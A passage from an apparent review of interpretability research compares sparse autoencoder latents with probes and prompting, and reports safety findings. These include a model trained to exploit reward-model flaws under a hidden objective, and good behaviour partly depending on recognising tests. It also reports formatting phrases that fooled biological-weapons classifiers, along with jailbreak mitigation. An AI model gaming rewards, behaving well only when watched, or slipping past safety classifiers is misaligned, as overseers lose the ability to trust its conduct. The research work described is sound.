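Prompting also improved much more with model size. Its average steering score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for latents stayed at about 0.16. If this continued in larger models, latents would fall further behind. But users can sometimes get around prompts with jailbreaks.

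Wu and colleagues note that the dictionaries' automatic labels often described particular tokens and missed more abstract meanings, which could have hurt the latents even though the concepts came from those labels. The detection results support this explanation. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised its AUC from 0.695 to 0.917, which removed most of the gap to the probes, but it did not improve steering.

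### Does choosing better latents help?

Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025). Some latents respond to a concept in the input, while others promote it in the output, and few do both strongly. When the researchers excluded latents with little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold, making the remaining latents competitive with supervised methods.

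This substantially corrects the *AXBENCH* result, because labels usually describe the texts that activate a latent rather than its effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) also treats the choice of latent as important, and studies whether researchers can predict a latent's side effects before they steer with it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds to *AXBENCH* by arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

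*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) also reports favourable results, using latents to make models resist jailbreaks. It compares 13 Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on the same layer but with different numbers of active latents. Neither this number nor the reconstruction error reliably predicted how well an autoencoder balanced safety against usefulness. The balance seemed to depend on whether the dictionary contained useful directions related to jailbreaks. The measures that the laboratories optimised in 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to choosing an autoencoder for steering.

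*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, a comparison from July 2026, includes Gemma 2 27B, which is larger than the models in *AXBENCH*. Supporters of latents often argue that latents change behaviour while disturbing the model less than ordinary steering vectors do. The study tests this by comparing the size of the disturbance when the effects on behaviour are equal, and the effects when the disturbances are equal.

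On Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, latents had a large advantage over ordinary steering applied at every layer. But some apparent successes were artifacts of the measurement. Removing many latents at once made the model write incoherent text, which an automated judge classed as unsafe. In a 2-billion-parameter model, a second judge did not confirm most of the supposed jailbreaks, and the model's reasoning ability collapsed. The study concludes that removing latents is not always a precise way to control a model.

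Latents may also do well when labelled examples are scarce, as Anthropic's seven cases suggested. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. With little labelled data, removing latents worked better than the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite Farrell and colleagues, who found latents less effective than simpler methods at removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

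### Finding what nobody had labelled

Discovery is harder to score than detection or steering because there is no list of right answers. The best evidence comes from cases where a dictionary led researchers to a finding they could then check.

Dictionary latents helped Anthropic find a weakness in its classifiers for biological weapons. A latent for academic formatting, active on phrases such as "use 2000 words", strongly pushed the classifier towards "harmless". Such phrases appeared mostly in harmless prompts in the synthetic training data. When the team added similar phrases to 300 harmful prompts, both kinds of classifier judged almost all of them harmless. The team also looked for weaknesses using raw activations, but the phrases it found, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", fooled the classifiers far less often.

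Kantamneni and colleagues made a similar discovery in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. An ordinary classifier could have led the researchers to the same flaw, because when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation.

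The dictionary still had practical advantages here. Labels for its latents were already available online, and it could separate several independent patterns, whereas an ordinary classifier combines them into one score. In another dataset, on grammar, a latent for ungrammatical text was more accurate than the ordinary classifier on mislabelled sentences.

### Audits of misbehaving models

In 2025, researchers began to use dictionaries to investigate unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team trained a model with a secret objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective,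 while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that worked. But the successful teams could also search the training data and study the model's behaviour, so the game does not show how much the dictionaries helped.

OpenAI's latent for morally dubious characters in GPT-4o is a clearer case of discovery, because the researchers found it without deciding in advance which concept to look for. Its activity also helped predict which models would misbehave in many areas after training on bad advice in one narrow area.

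Researchers may no longer need the dictionary once they know what to look for. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues reduced the same kind of misbehaviour in an open Qwen model by using a direction calculated from differences between average activations.

Anthropic has also used latents in a *system card*, the report that a company publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, it looked for latents whose activity during tests of the model's behaviour had increased over training. Some of the largest increases were in latents for fake or suspicious content. Suppressing representations of this kind sometimes made the model behave worse, which suggested that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising the tests. This work helped Anthropic interpret its safety results, but it did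 not compare dictionaries with other methods.

### Which method suits which task

A linear probe is a better choice than a sparse autoencoder for detecting a known concept if labelled examples are available or a language model can write them. The evidence comes from more than a hundred datasets and a more realistic test by Google DeepMind. Prompting is the first method to try for steering a model towards a known concept, followed by fine-tuning. Carefully chosen latents may work as well as other steering vectors, and they are most attractive when examples are scarce.

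A dictionary is most useful at the start of an investigation, when researchers do not yet know which concept matters. They can use it to form a hypothesis, then collect examples and train a probe to monitor for the concept. This avoids relying on a single latent, which may not be active every time the concept appears. Wu and colleagues likewise describe supervised and unsupervised dictionaries as complementary.

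These comparisons mostly involve open models with at most 27 billion parameters and dictionaries of at most a million latents. Nobody has published a comparably broad test on the largest dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. Those dictionaries contain more specific concepts, which might help with rare dangers, but the simpler methods would also be applied to a more capable model.
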